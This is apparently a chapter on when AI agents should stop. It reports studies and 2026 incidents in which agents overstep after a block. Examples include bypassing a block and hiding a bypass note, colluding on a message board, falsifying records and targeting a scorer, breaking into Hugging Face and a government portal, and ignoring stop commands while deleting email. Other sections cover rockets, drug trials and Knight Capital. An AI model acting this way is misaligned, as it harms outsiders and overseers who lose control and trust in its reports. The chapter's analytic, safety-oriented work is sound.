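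But the run used Claude Code's goal mode, which makes an agent persist until it reaches a goal set by the user, so the harness prompted it to continue. The agent responded that it "should try harder to actually get the data" and found two ways around the block. Through them it reached the real website and confirmed that the file wasn't there. By then it had also added a working way around the block to the saved note. It kept looking for the file at other addresses. In its final answer, the agent told the user that it had got around the block but did not mention the note. Jha and colleagues did not test whether a later agent would have used it.

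The task had not changed between the stop and the restart. The agent had no new evidence that the file existed and no permission to get around the block. The harness had only added an instruction to continue. The user had turned on goal mode, but probably didn't intend to authorise this.

In the pilot, 40 runs in goal mode produced 52 behaviours graded medium or high severity, a third more than the 39 in 40 normal-mode runs. With so few runs, chance could account for some of the increase. About two-thirds of these behaviours succeeded in each mode (35 of 52 and 26 of 39), so the agent seems to have tried more things without getting any better at them. It searched the web and the local computer too widely in goal mode, but rarely or never in normal mode. Opus 4.8 reported its behaviour more often than the other models did, leaving out 32% of it.

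### Automated grading and generous permissions

A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, did most of the grading. On a sample of 260 behaviours, its grades matched those of human experts 96.5% of the time for type of behaviour and 89% for severity. Jha and colleagues also had a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, check 150 of the runs marked unsafe, and it found unsafe behaviour in 82% of them. If the second model were right in every disagreement and the first had missed no unsafe runs, the overall rate would fall from 65% to about 53%.

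People may also disagree about what should count. An agent that looks in a web archive for another copy of a missing public file may be doing what its user would want, but a broad search like this could count as medium severity. So could drafting an email without sending it, or advising the user to loosen a file's permissions. The emails in the experiment were simulated, and a check of the network records found no unauthorised contact with outsiders. The rate would probably be lower if it included only actions that most users would object to, but nobody has measured by how much.

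The agents also had generous permissions. Codex, Claw Code and Claude Code had full access to the files and command line of their simulated computers. In the two errors involving protected files, the agent could use administrator rights without a password. A user who set up a computer that way and asked for a value from a protected file might be glad to get it. Jha and colleagues argue that many people run agents with this much access. Leaving out those two errors lowers the rate in the main runs from 65% to 60%, so the result does not depend on them.

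There was also no user to consult during a run, so an agent could stop and report but could not ask a question and continue with the answer. Jha and colleagues describe their findings as a lower bound because they tested only seven errors, one at a time. That is reasonable for the variety of unsafe behaviour, since other errors would probably produce other kinds. But 65% is not a lower bound on how often agents misbehave in everyday use, where many tasks run into no error at all.

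### Overstepping when the task is possible

An agent can exceed its permission even when its task is possible. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks that an agent could always complete within its instructions. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, started with 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user had authorised. From these they built 286 tasks, each with a list of actions that would count as overstepping.

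In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent finds the right solution, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, which the user never authorised.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, in three harnesses and at two levels of reasoning effort. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, with both extremes in the same harness but with different models. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% at high effort and 19.3% at low). Agents overstepped about as often when the action would do direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%), so testing only for harmful actions would miss many of these cases.

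The 19.2% and the 65% in the Cornell study don't show that agents misbehave three times as often when a task is impossible. The Cornell researchers counted a wide range of risky behaviour, including some that agents only planned, while Zhang and colleagues counted only the actions listed for each task. The two studies also used different tasks, models and harnesses. The 19.2% is not the rate in ordinary use either, because the tasks came from cases where an agent had already gone wrong, and they put the agent under some pressure to do so again.

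Most of that pressure came from innocent sources, such as an unhelpful setting or a message from a colleague, but in some tasks it came from a malicious instruction planted where the agent would read it. Agents overstepped more often under the innocent pressures (23.5%) than under the malicious ones (17.6%). This may be because developers have trained models to resist planted instructions but have paid less attention to everyday pressures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach models to avoid harm more than to stay within their authority.

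Unlike the agents in the Cornell study, these agents could contact a simulated user, who answered questions and refused any proposal that went too far. Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The refusals may have prevented some oversteps. But the agents chose whether to ask, so the difference could also have arisen because the more cautious models asked more often, or because agents were more likely to ask when the limits of the task were already clear.

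## Agents that went beyond a blocked task in 2026

On 8 May 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files stored on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI, which described the case in a technical report that August, had not meant the task to be impossible. After working on it for a long time, the agent tried to break into an internal service that supplied software packages in order to reach the internet, but failed.

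Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, and left a note in the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. By the end of May, the agents had improvised a message board, and some had used what they learned there to get onto the internet without permission. Both cases began much like the search for supplier-review.pdf.

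People at OpenAI saw parts of this and let the work continue. An internal team noticed the board and the unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to a message board again, and those on call advised that the running test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an outage. OpenAI took the service offline, applied fixes and resumed testing on 7 July. Its incident-response leaders still did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered.

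### The July attack on Hugging Face

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether an agent can turn a software weakness into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target program, and its instructions allowed it to use only one specified weakness to get in. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments, without the standing instructions and checks that it uses in its products. In OpenAI's later tests, those instructions and checks made such break-ins much rarer.

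Some of the tasks were impossible, because the specified weakness did not lead to the data. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since 30% of the tasks would be about 270, which is more than 198. The creators' estimate may be too high, or models may have got some answers by a route that the instructions ruled out. The record of failure also doesn't prove that all 198 tasks are impossible, though by Anthropic's rule of thumb it points to broken tasks.

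Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Since models had solved the other 700 at least once, a task that no model had solved was far more likely to come up than one that some model had:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times.

Part of this gap may exist because an agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while an agent that can't solve it keeps running and has longer to find the board. Agents were also more likely to take part the more reasoning OpenAI allowed them, and in some runs it allowed far more than its products do. This too may just be because longer runs gave them more chances. Zhang and colleagues found that extra reasoning had almost no effect, but all their tasks were possible.

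OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nearly all were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

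The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside cut them off, though the investigators don't know what. Hugging Face locked out the others on 13 July. One of those agents found that a service had stopped responding and decided to wait for it to recover. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

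The 1,200 agents that used the board were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. If OpenAI launched 20,000 and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had a task that no model had ever solved, and at least 3,200 of those never used the board. Some may have reported that the task was impossible and stopped, as they should have. Others may have cheated alone or run out of budget. The investigators studied only agents that had used the board, so they could not count the runs that stopped properly. Probably few did, since OpenAI reports that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task.

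### From solving the task to passing it

The agent that started the July board had already spent hours probing the software service, partly to find a way to cheat, when it concluded that its task was impossible. The weakness it was supposed to use could never reveal the data, because the program discarded the output. The agent could have reported this and stopped, but instead it posted a message asking other agents for ideas.

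Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to produce the hidden data without attacking the target programs, and their aim was now to get the right answer by any route. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. Their aim then changed again, to making an answer obtained another way look legitimate.

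Agents tried to falsify their own records, replace the target programs with easier ones and tamper with the scoring. One agent, which had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, took over the founder's notes and sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues found falsified output in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of it in small tests. By 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

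There was no such scorer. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer, so the agents could have passed on the first night by submitting what they had. They did all the later work, including the break-in, because they were mistaken about how OpenAI would grade them.

The attack grew out of the agents' search for information about scoring. They targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 11 July one agent showed that it could read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours by then joined the attack.

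This is mission drift, and it happened within days. As with the archive of cattle blood, each new aim served the one before it. To pass, an agent needed to know about the scorer, and to learn about the scorer it needed someone else's records. The head of department approved each step of the archive, but nobody with authority approved the agents' steps.

The agents asked one another for approval. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. The break-in continued throughout. These exchanges were not re-authorisation, because no agent on the board was entitled to approve anything.

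Some agents concluded that they could no longer pass because their records already showed the illegitimate answer. Other agents recruited those that still had budget for experiments that would probably wreck the recruits' runs. One agent with a very large budget left wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." OpenAI had granted that budget for a particular task, so the agent didn't need to find another use for it and could have stopped with the rest unspent.

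Many agents wrote that the attack went beyond what they were allowed to do. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back from particular steps, such as deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and one recognised the activity as malicious and took no part. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person. None alerted anyone, and one noted that there was no user to tell. An easy way to report an impossible task might have helped, as it did with GPT-5 in ImpossibleBench.

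### Three explanations

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents. The main evidence for the role of impossible tasks is the 93% figure, and the main evidence for persistence is that participation rose with reasoning effort. The timing on 11 July supports the influence of other agents, since the share of agents attacking Hugging Face rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of the first success. These are patterns in one incident, so to separate the three causes, OpenAI would have to remove one at a time and run the tests again.

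Its own report also suggests that the combination is less rare than it claims. On 8 May, the agent with the spreadsheet tried to break into an internal service even though it had no messages from other agents. Messages from other agents probably explain the scale of the July attack better than they explain why agents began to overstep.

Wijk and colleagues asked what the agents were after. They had AI analysts label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

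| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions online. If that were their main aim, a developer could try to prevent it by keeping the solutions out of reach. But these agents already had a way to produce the answer and were trying to get a pass, so hiding solutions would not have been enough.

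The labels are fairly weak evidence, however. They came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and they warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The two main motives are also hard to tell apart, because records of earlier runs could contain both solutions and clues about scoring. Finally, an agent's written reasoning may not show what caused it to act.

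A third explanation is that the agents did what training had rewarded. The best evidence for this also comes from OpenAI, which reviewed its training runs. In one, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, using an interface with no way to set it. The agent gave itself greater access to the computer, changed the time and received a reward. In another, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and was also rewarded.

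OpenAI found that this kind of probing was especially common when tools an agent expected were missing or broken, and that it increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model. This looks like a real example of training reinforcing workarounds, as in the earlier arithmetic.

It is less obvious why an agent trained to earn passes would give up its own chance of one to help others. OpenAI suggests that agents learned in training to cooperate through an official collaboration tool, and then also cooperated through unapproved channels. This may be right, but if reward can explain both selfish and self-sacrificing behaviour, the explanation needs a separate test. That would require training two versions of a model, with and without these rewards, and giving both the same blocked tasks. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover training, so the only evidence on this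 point comes from OpenAI.

The three explanations are compatible. An impossible task may prompt a break-in, but only from an agent already inclined to try one, and reward is a plausible source of that inclination. The reward explanation is therefore probably the most fundamental, though nobody has tested it directly on this model.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, another internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, the agent was supposed to use published statistics to research public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

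The agent did not get what it was looking for by the normal route. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it then tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks and wrote files to an internal server.

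By then the agent had changed its objective. Someone had asked for public figures, and the attempt on the health institute was aimed at figures that were not public. The published accounts don't show whether spending in that much detail was available on another public page. If it wasn't, the task was impossible by the permitted means, and the agent should have said so. If it was, the agent had abandoned the permitted search too soon.

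The direct harm seems to have been small. The portal held non-sensitive statistics, and Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of some internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file.

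The government did not learn of the break-in for 83 days. Emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November record the delay. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past runs. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at the agency's public address for reporting security problems. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

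Reporting is a closing action, and here both the company and the agent were slow to do it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He also agreed that the break-in might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

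OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. In one case, a model researching wildfire statistics obtained details of a state parks database that the service had not meant to make public. TechRadar does not report whether the agent had first been blocked, so this may not be the same kind of case as the Medicare one. Anthropic told the same hearing that it knew of no incidents involving its agents and Australian government websites.

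### How many incidents begin with a block

In June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a wider collection, listed 44 incidents in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, including 21 in Anthropic's reports on its models. Companies supplied the other two anonymously. Twenty-five of the incidents involved both deception and overreach, in which the agent knowingly went beyond its task.

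METR graded all 44 incidents for overreach and deception, but the grades don't cover how each incident began, so the totals don't show how many started with a blocked or failed task. Readers could try to count these from the full list of cases, but METR notes that public information about many cases is very limited, so the count would probably miss unreported blocks.

Even a complete count would not show how often a block leads to trouble, because it would leave out agents that met a block, said so and stopped. The actual count is also incomplete. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, but catalogued only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It took its public cases from what companies chose to publish, so Anthropic's large share may reflect fuller reporting rather than worse behaviour.

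In a much larger search, OpenAI has been reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and by October it had informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents. Dividing the number of organisations by the number of runs would give a tiny rate, but not a useful one, because several runs may have affected the same organisation and a run that broke only OpenAI's own rules would not lead to a notice to anyone else. Most of the runs may also have had tasks that the agent could complete. To estimate the risk from a blocked task, OpenAI would have to find the runs in which the agent was blocked and count how many of those ended with an honest report.

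## How to set a termination condition

Nobody knows how often a blocked agent stops and says so, but whoever sets a task can decide in advance when it should. A usable termination condition has five parts: something to observe, a threshold, a date or budget, someone or something that checks, and an exact statement of what stops. For supplier-review.pdf, they might be:

| Part | In the search for the file |
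|---|---|
| What to observe | Whether the file is in the shared folder or the archive |
| Threshold | One complete search of each finds nothing |
| Date or budget | Ten minutes, and no later than half past one |
| Who checks | The harness checks the time, and the agent checks the folders |
| What stops | All searching, and all email except a report to the user |

The threshold is based on what a search finds, because an agent may never be able to prove that a file exists nowhere. The time limit is for an archive so big that a complete search would run past the meeting. The last row is there because "stop" is ambiguous, and an agent could stop searching folders and start writing to the suppliers.

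### The first H3 rocket

On 7 March 2023 Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched the first H3 rocket, carrying a three-ton Earth-observation satellite. JAXA's failure report, *H3 ロケット試験機 1 号機打上げ失敗の原因究明に係る報告書* (2023), gives the times. The stages separated 304 seconds after lift-off, as planned. The second-stage engine should have reached thrust at 316 seconds and burned for about 11 minutes, but it never ignited. The rocket coasted up to 632 kilometres and began to fall. At 835 seconds JAXA sent the command to destroy it because there was "no possibility of achieving the mission" (JAXA, *The first information on the result of H3 Launch Vehicle test flight*, 2023).

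The five parts here are reconstructed from the reason JAXA gave afterwards, and the controllers may have worked from a rule with different wording. The observable was the rocket's speed, which peaked at about half of what a stable orbit requires and then fell, according to Spaceflight Now's *Japan's flagship H3 rocket fails on first test flight*. The threshold was the speed needed for orbit, and the flight plan set the time by which the engine had to be increasing the rocket's speed. Range controllers made the decision, and their command ended the flight.

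A second, automatic condition had already been triggered inside the rocket. The controller that powered the engine's valves and igniter had two supply lines, and each shut itself off if it detected an abnormal current. The designers had decided against keeping the backup line on regardless, because a faulty line could damage the equipment it powered. Just after the ignition signal, both lines detected a fault and shut off. JAXA later tested the cutoff and found that it worked as intended.

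JAXA had also prepared for what would happen after a stop. The second stage carried a destruct device, and the authorities had warned ships and aircraft away from the zone where the first stage was due to fall. JAXA calculated that the debris landed in that zone, so the destruct command served as a closing action as well as ending the mission.

The eighth H3 rocket failed in December 2025 in a way that a check on speed could not catch. The structure holding its navigation satellite broke as the nose cone opened. MEXT's *H3 ロケット８号機打上げ失敗の原因究明に係る調査・安全小委員会 報告書* (2026), from Japan's science ministry, concludes that the satellite came off, along with part of its mount, when the stages separated. The second stage then finished its first burn on the planned path without the satellite. The failure became visible only when the second burn cut out early. The objective was to put a satellite into orbit,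 and the rocket's course was only a proxy for that, though stopping sooner might have gained nothing. The following month, investigators worked out what had happened, with a lot of help from the onboard cameras.

### How many failures to allow

A launch is a single attempt. An agent can usually try again, so its threshold may have to be a number of failures.

Suppose a task is solvable with probability *q*. If it is solvable, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. Success is worth *V*, and each attempt costs *c* and does expected harm *h*, including harm to outsiders. The next attempt succeeds with probability *q* × *p*, so it is worth making as long as

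*q* × *p* × *V* ≥ *c* + *h*.

Each failure lowers *q*. An impossible task always produces a failure, while a solvable one does so with probability 1 − *p*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the task is solvable after *n* failures in a row is

*q*ₙ = *q*(1 − *p*)ⁿ ÷ [*q*(1 − *p*)ⁿ + (1 − *q*)].

Take *q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.3, *V* = 10 and *c* = 0.5, with no harm to anyone. The first attempt is worth 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.4, far more than its cost. After one failure the chance that the task is solvable drops to 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.2) = 74%, and the next attempt is worth 2.2. Later failures bring it down further:

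| Failures so far | Chance that the task is solvable | Value of the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 2.40 |
| 3 | 58% | 1.74 |
| 5 | 40% | 1.21 |
| 6 | 32% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 19% | 0.56 |
| 9 | 14% | 0.42 |

Another attempt is still just worth its cost of 0.5 after eight failures but not after nine, so the agent should stop after the ninth. If each attempt also does expected harm of 0.5, the next one has to be worth at least 1, and the agent should stop after six failures.

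You can get the same answer without a table by using odds. The odds that the task is solvable start at 4 to 1, and each failure multiplies them by 0.7. The break-even chance is 0.5 ÷ (0.3 × 10) = 1/6, or odds of 0.2. The limit is the smallest number of failures, *n*, for which 4 × 0.7ⁿ is less than 0.2, which is 9. With the harm included, the break-even chance is 1/3, the odds are 0.5, and the limit is 6.

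This rule only needs to compare the value of the next attempt with its cost. A success ends the task, and a failure always makes the next attempt worth less. So if the next attempt isn't worth making, neither are later ones, and they can't make up the loss. In the earlier example of the 8 million project, by contrast, it was worth paying 0.2 million for a test because good news would have justified spending more.

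The argument no longer holds if failed attempts teach the agent something that raises *p*, or if a later attempt would take fewer resources. A losing attempt may then be worth making for the sake of the next one. If the harm grows with each attempt, the argument still holds and the limit comes sooner. The argument also requires the attempts to be of the same kind. An agent that fails nine times with the permitted tools and then tries a borrowed password has changed both the method and the likely harm, so this doesn't count as a tenth attempt. It has also gone beyond its permission, which no value of *V* can justify.

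Few users could estimate *p*, but the limit does not need to be exact. In the example without harm, the best limit is nine, which gives an average net gain of 5.50 per task. A limit of six gives 5.28, twelve gives 5.37, and twenty gives 4.66. With a limit of nine, the agent gives up on some tasks it could have solved, and these make up about 3% of all tasks.

Overestimating the chance that the task is solvable does more damage. If that chance is really 30%, the right limit is three failures, which gains about 0.6 per task on average. Someone who believes the chance is 80% will allow nine failures and lose about 0.75 per task. This is a reason to get the starting estimate from someone other than the project's champion.

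### Futility rules in clinical trials

Drug trials use the most developed termination conditions of this sort. A trial may enrol thousands of patients over several years, so its sponsor wants to know early if it is going to fail. Stopping early also spares patients the side effects of a drug that doesn't help them. The trial's plan therefore often includes a futility rule and an interim analysis, in which an independent committee usually applies the rule to the results so far.

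The usual measure is *conditional power*, the probability that the finished trial will show a statistically significant benefit, given the results so far and an assumption about the remaining results. The choice of assumption can determine whether this probability is high or low.

Suppose statisticians measure a drug's lead over placebo in standard errors, a unit of chance variation, and the trial needs a final lead of at least 1.96. Halfway through, the lead is 0.5. The first half of the data will contribute 0.5 × √0.5 = 0.35 to the final figure. The second half will contribute a random amount with a standard deviation of √0.5 = 0.71 and an average that depends on how well the drug works.

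If the drug keeps doing as poorly as it has so far, the second half will add another 0.35 on average, giving an expected final lead of 0.71 and a conditional power of about 4%. If the drug instead works as well as the planners hoped when they designed the trial to have a 90% chance of success, the second half will add 1.62 on average, giving an expected final lead of 1.97 and a conditional power of about 51%. With the same data, a rule that stops the trial when conditional power is below 20% would end it under the first assumption and continue it under the second.

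Conditional power corresponds to *q* × *p* in the stopping formula. A fixed cutoff such as 20% doesn't account for the value of success or the cost of continuing, unless whoever chose it considered them. A trial of a treatment for a common, incurable disease could be worth finishing at a much lower conditional power if it were unlikely to harm its patients.

The trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, are a hard test for futility rules. Biogen and its partner Eisai ran two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 3,300 patients in total. The primary outcome was the change in an 18-point dementia score over 18 months. In March 2019 the companies stopped both trials after an interim analysis showed that conditional power was below the 20% cutoff.

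By then more patients had completed the 18 months than the interim analysis had included. That October, Biogen announced that in the larger dataset the high dose had slowed decline by 22% in EMERGE, a statistically significant difference of about 0.4 points. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had done slightly worse than those on placebo.

The futility analysis had pooled the two trials to predict the remaining results, assuming the drug worked equally well in both. The results were already diverging, though the assumption was a natural one for two trials with the same design. EMERGE's conditional power, calculated from its own data, was well above 20%. The rule had a clear observable, threshold and date, and an independent committee to check it, but its weakness was that it relied on the pooled forecast.

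Stopping was not necessarily a mistake. One success and one failure in a matching pair of trials is poor evidence that a drug works, and the trials might still have disagreed if both had finished. Continuing also carried risks, since about four in ten patients on the high dose developed swelling or small bleeds in the brain, usually without symptoms. But stopping removed the best chance of finding out whether EMERGE's result would hold in the patients who had not yet finished.

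The later history was no clearer. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted that the evidence was inadequate. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021 because it cleared the protein amyloid from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. The FDA did not base the approval on slower decline, the trials' primary outcome. In 2022 Medicare restricted coverage largely to patients in trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

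Trial statisticians usually treat futility rules as advice that a sponsor may override. Ignoring one cannot increase the risk of approving a useless drug, because the drug still has to pass the full test at the end. Overriding a rule is therefore reasonable when its forecast looks wrong, but a hopeful sponsor can also use that freedom to avoid stopping. A plan can limit that freedom by naming in advance the findings that would justify continuing, such as a large difference between the two trials.

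### Whether setting a rule in advance helps

Some experiments suggest that setting a stopping rule changes what a manager does, even though she can break it. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways of reducing escalation of commitment among people investing in a struggling product. One that worked was to set minimum targets in advance, on the understanding that missing them would mean a change of policy. Judging people on how they made the decision rather than how it turned out also helped.

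Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) studied failing product launches in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*. They found that giving people better information at the time of the decision did not reduce their commitment to the product, but having them commit to a decision rule beforehand did, as did handing the decision to somebody new. This fits the self-justification account of escalation, since someone defending an earlier choice can explain away a new sales report more easily than a cutoff she set herself before the results came in.

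Budgets are the most familiar kind of preset rule, but they can make people stop too early. Heath (1995) found that people tended to overspend when they had set no budget or when their spending was hard to track. If they did have a budget, they often stopped when they reached it, even if the next payment would have brought in more than it cost.

Suppose a project has spent its whole budget of 10 million and needs 1 million more for a 50% chance of a result worth 20 million. The extra million has an expected return of 10 million, so stopping would be a bad mistake. A budget tracks money already spent, which is a sunk cost. It is still useful because it is easy to measure and because running out is often a sign that something has gone wrong. The safest use of a budget is to end work under the original plan when the money runs out and require a new decision about whether to continue.

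These experiments were short, and the participants had little to lose by obeying the rule. They support setting a rule early and letting someone else apply it, but they can't show how often a real company would stick to that arrangement with a factory half built.

### Knight Capital's missing count

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept placing orders that it had already completed, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

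Knight's software filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. An old part of the program, called Power Peg, used a running count of the shares traded to determine when to stop sending orders. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop.

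Seven years later, Knight wrote new code that reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and no second person checked. When the market opened, that server ran Power Peg, which sent order after order without counting how much had already been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders were complete, but had no way to pass this on.

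Knight had other safeguards, and each lacked one of the five parts. Unmatched trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing linked the limit to the software that sent the orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times that limit. Senior staff saw the account filling up when trading opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, sent no automatic warnings and lagged when trading was heavy. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

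Nobody had told the technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they tried to repair it while it was trading. One attempt removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute of trading. At that rate, even a weak suspicion would have justified disconnecting first and investigating afterwards. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since it already had one for certain strategies in one of its trading groups. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data. It fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could fail in a similar way.

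### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails without asking. She told it to stop three times in three minutes from her phone, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

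Yue believes the model lost the instruction to wait because a summary of the earlier text left it out. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so many harnesses replace older text with a shorter summary when a run gets close to that limit. Engineers call this compaction, and Yue's inbox was big enough to trigger it.

*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. But that inbox was too small to put the instruction at risk. Knight's counter also worked until something elsewhere changed, and nobody tested it again. A test of a termination condition has to include the circumstances in which it is likely to fail, which for an agent means a run long enough to force compaction.

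Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete emails. The commands in Yue's screenshot target every email older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep, which would be many emails but not the whole inbox.

The explanation also comes from Yue alone, and it is incomplete. Compaction could have removed her first instruction, but that doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she later told it to stop. The harness may have held those messages until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Either way, she couldn't stop the agent from her phone, because she could only send it more text.

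### Limits outside the model

Yue wanted suggestions, so the agent needed permission to read her email but not to delete it. If the harness had blocked deletions until she approved a list, the agent could not have deleted anything before then, even if it forgot her instruction.

Keeping the instruction in the model's memory might not be enough. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's database. When asked why, the agent quoted a standing rule against destructive commands unless the user requested them, and said it had broken that rule. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but this agent evidently still had access to the rule.

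The harness, or some other program that the agent cannot change, should enforce the important limits. It should keep the time, count the steps and attempts, and withdraw tools when a limit is reached. It also needs a stop control that works without the model's cooperation and covers any background programs and helper agents. Written instructions are still useful for judgements that software can't make, such as whether a document is the right one. Jha and colleagues caution that most existing defences of this kind assume an attacker is trying to mislead the agent, so it is unclear how well they would restrain an agent that is only trying too hard to be helpful.

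The harness should also accept "cannot be done" as a result. It can let the agent report that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer needed, the three endings in the 1990 definition of commitment, and not restart the agent after any of them. In the Opus 4.8 run, goal mode recognised only "achieved".

Agents could abuse such an exit to avoid hard tasks. To make that easier to spot, the harness can require a short report listing what the agent tried, what blocked it and what extra permission would help. A user who reads "I searched the shared folder and the archive" may remember that her colleague keeps drafts somewhere else. In that case the task was possible, and she can correct the mistake with one message.

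### What step limits cost

The simplest limit for a harness to apply is a maximum number of steps. Jha and colleagues estimated what such a limit would do to their main runs. They counted how many of the 1,244 runs with unsafe behaviour it would have prevented, and how many of 406 successful error-free runs it would have cut off:

| Maximum steps | Unsafe runs prevented | Successful runs cut off |
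|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 35% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% |
| 20 | 5% | 4% |

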